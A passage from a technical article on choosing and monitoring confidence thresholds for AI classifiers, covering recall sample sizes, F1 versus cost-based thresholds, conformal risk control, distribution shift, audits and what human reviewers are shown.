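A hundred logs give only a rough estimate of recall. If 40 of them contained failures (an assumed figure) and a model caught 32, its measured recall would be 80%, but its long-run recall could plausibly be from 65% to 90%. The model would have to catch at least 37 of the 40 to show with 95% confidence that its long-run recall is at least 80%.

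Husain and Saha recommend five-fold cross-validation, which chooses the threshold on 80 logs and tests it on the other 20, repeating this five times with a different 20 each time. This keeps the test cases separate from those used to choose the threshold, but each test fold would contain only eight failures, so one more miss would lower its recall by 12.5 percentage points. If no threshold meets the minimums, they advise reporting that instead of relaxing them.

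### Tuning for F1 or for cost

F1 is easy to calculate from three counts:

F1 = 2 × failures caught / (2 × failures caught + false alarms + failures missed)

It contains no prices. The table shows two invented thresholds for 100 logs with 40 failures.

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 36 | 28 |
| Failures missed | 4 | 12 |
| False alarms | 14 | 2 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
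| Cost if a miss costs $50 and a false alarm $5 | $270 | $610 |
| Cost if a miss costs $5 and a false alarm $50 | $720 | $160 |

If the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is B / (A + B), the formula given earlier, where A is the cost of a miss and B is the cost of a false alarm. This threshold is 0.09 for the first set of costs and 0.91 for the second. The default of 0.50 is right when the two mistakes cost the same.

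When probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the maximum F1. If the maximum F1 is 0.80, the threshold is 0.40, which minimizes expected cost only if a false alarm costs two thirds as much as a miss. A better model would change this implied ratio even if the business's actual costs stayed the same.

F1 makes more sense where nobody can quantify the harm of either mistake, as when a search engine decides how many results to show. Lin used the corrected probabilities to pick the cut-off with the highest expected F1 for each query. This method did better than always showing ten results and as well as a threshold tuned on the earlier test set.

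Abnormal's test of 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Large chat models led its first ranking, which used a composite score built largely on F1. But Abnormal's product removes suspected attacks from the inbox, so customers never see a legitimate email that it flags by mistake. Abnormal also measured how many attacks each model caught at 99% precision. Most models, including every open model that Abnormal ran itself, caught only a small fraction of the attacks, while OpenAI's Decisions API caught most of what a much more expensive chat model caught.

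### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Raising a confidence threshold leaves fewer answers, but a larger share of them are correct. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured this with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. When the model answered nearly everything, 53% of its answers were false. Keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest written confidence reduced this to 32%.

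The paper's own method lets the model decide whether to answer. The prompt includes a request for a confidence figure, some principles of honesty, and a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Answering has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.7, so a model that followed the scoring rule perfectly would be wrong in less than 30% of its answers. GPT-5 mini was wrong in 35.5% of its answers, at the same coverage as before. On two other models, the method targeted likely errors better than the confidence threshold did, but the prompt doesn't guarantee an error rate on any of these models.

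*Conformal risk control* does give a guarantee. The developer defines a loss that has a maximum and that can't grow when the threshold rises. For the help desk, a ticket's loss is 1 if the software forwards it to the wrong team without review, and 0 otherwise. With *n* labeled tickets and a limit of α, the developer picks the lowest threshold for which

(automatic errors among the labeled tickets + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

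With 1,000 labeled tickets and a limit of 2%, the threshold may let through at most 19 errors. The added 1 counts the next ticket as an error because nobody knows its outcome yet. The probability that the software misroutes the next ticket is then at most 2%, averaged over the random draw of both the labeled tickets and the next one.

The 2% is a share of all tickets, including those that people handle. If only 40% of tickets pass the threshold, up to 5% of those the software forwards could be wrong.

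A developer who wants to limit errors among the forwarded tickets can use the sample sizes from the previous section instead. The developer lists the thresholds beforehand, starts with the strictest, and moves down until one fails the test. For a target of 95% accuracy, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Tickets that pass | Errors | Tickets needed for that many errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
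| 0.95 | 120 | 1 | 93 | Passes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 181 | Passes |
| 0.85 | 300 | 12 | More than 300 | Fails |

The help desk would use 0.90. The tickets at 0.85 were 96% right, above the 95% target, but a system slightly less than 95% accurate could easily produce the same result. Stopping at the first failure limits the chance of picking a threshold that misses the target to at most 5%, even though the developer tried several.

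Both methods need labeled tickets that resemble future ones. For conformal risk control, the precise condition is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the labeled tickets and the next one would not change the probability of the data. A random sample from a stable stream meets this condition, but last winter's tickets may not if the company starts selling in Brazil in the summer.

Neither guarantee applies to a single ticket, and neither does calibration. An overall error rate of 2% could come from a rate of 1% on routine messages, which make up 90% of the total, and 11% on the rest. If the developer can recognize the harder messages in advance, they can set a separate threshold for those messages, but this requires more labels.

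### What voids a threshold

A threshold belongs to one model version, one question, one option list and one population.

| Change | Effect | How the developer can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any probability may move | Version identifier in the log; rerunning saved cases |
| Reworded question | The answer may refer to a different event | Comparison of the logged wording |
| Changed option list | Probabilities and computed confidence shift | Comparison of the logged list |
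| Changed population | The same number is right more or less often | Random audits |

The first three show up in the software's own records, so the program can stop acting automatically until somebody has repeated the test. To detect silent updates, the developer can save a few hundred inputs and resend them every week. Jev's probabilities already vary by about 0.012 on average between identical requests, so only a clearly larger shift would suggest that the model has changed.

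A change in the population is harder to notice because the model may work exactly as before. In Google PAIR's rain forecast example, calibration drops when it starts to rain less often, even though the scores stay the same. Precision can also fall sharply. A filter that catches 80% of attacks and flags 0.5% of legitimate emails has a precision of 99% on a test set where 40% of the emails are attacks, but 62% in an inbox where 1% are.

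If only the mix of messages has changed, and each kind still looks the same, the developer can correct the probabilities without labeling a whole new set. To do so, they multiply the odds of each prediction by the event's new overall odds and divide by its old overall odds. Suppose half the tickets used to be technical and a fifth are now, so the overall odds have fallen from 1 to 0.25. A calibrated probability of 0.90 that a ticket is technical has odds of 9, which become 9 × 0.25 / 1 = 2.25, a probability of 0.69.

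Monitoring the inputs and the model's answers can miss changes in which answers are correct. A sudden rise in coverage, or in the share of tickets routed to one team, is a useful warning and needs no labels. But if the company decides that billing will now handle Stripe failures, the correct team changes while the messages and the model's answers stay the same.

Random audits catch this, but slowly. Suppose a help desk audits 100 automatically forwarded tickets a week and normally finds 2% wrong. An alarm set at five or more errors would give a false alarm about once every 20 weeks. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would go off in only 37% of weeks, so the help desk would take nearly three weeks on average to notice. Where mistakes are serious, it makes sense to audit more tickets or add up the results over several weeks.

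Only testing can show whether a correction still works on new data. Lin's still worked between two editions of the same kind of search test. Islam quotes Rafe and Das as calling transfer "a hypothesis rather than a finding" for their own study, which covered one state, one model version and one set of questions.

### What the reviewer sees

Cases below the threshold go to people, whose mistakes also count when judging the rule. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance to its user. Stating the system's overall accuracy, which the paper describes as the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Telling participants how the system had done on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the system was confident and wrong.

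Participants who made better decisions didn't report understanding the system better. The paper is about physicians, so a help desk would have to test whether the result holds for its own staff.

The finding is consistent with how thresholds work. A reviewer mostly sees the cases on which the model is weakest, so an overall accuracy of 91% doesn't describe those cases. A more useful note for the Stripe ticket might be: "Of 40 earlier messages about failed payment connections, 26 belonged with the technical team." With so few cases, the long-run share could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, so the note should include the count to show the reviewer how limited the evidence is.

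Reviews are less suitable as labels when the reviewer has seen a note with the model's answer and its record. A help desk that wants both the notes and suitable labels can withhold the answer and record in a small random share of reviews and use only those reviews for the next calibration.
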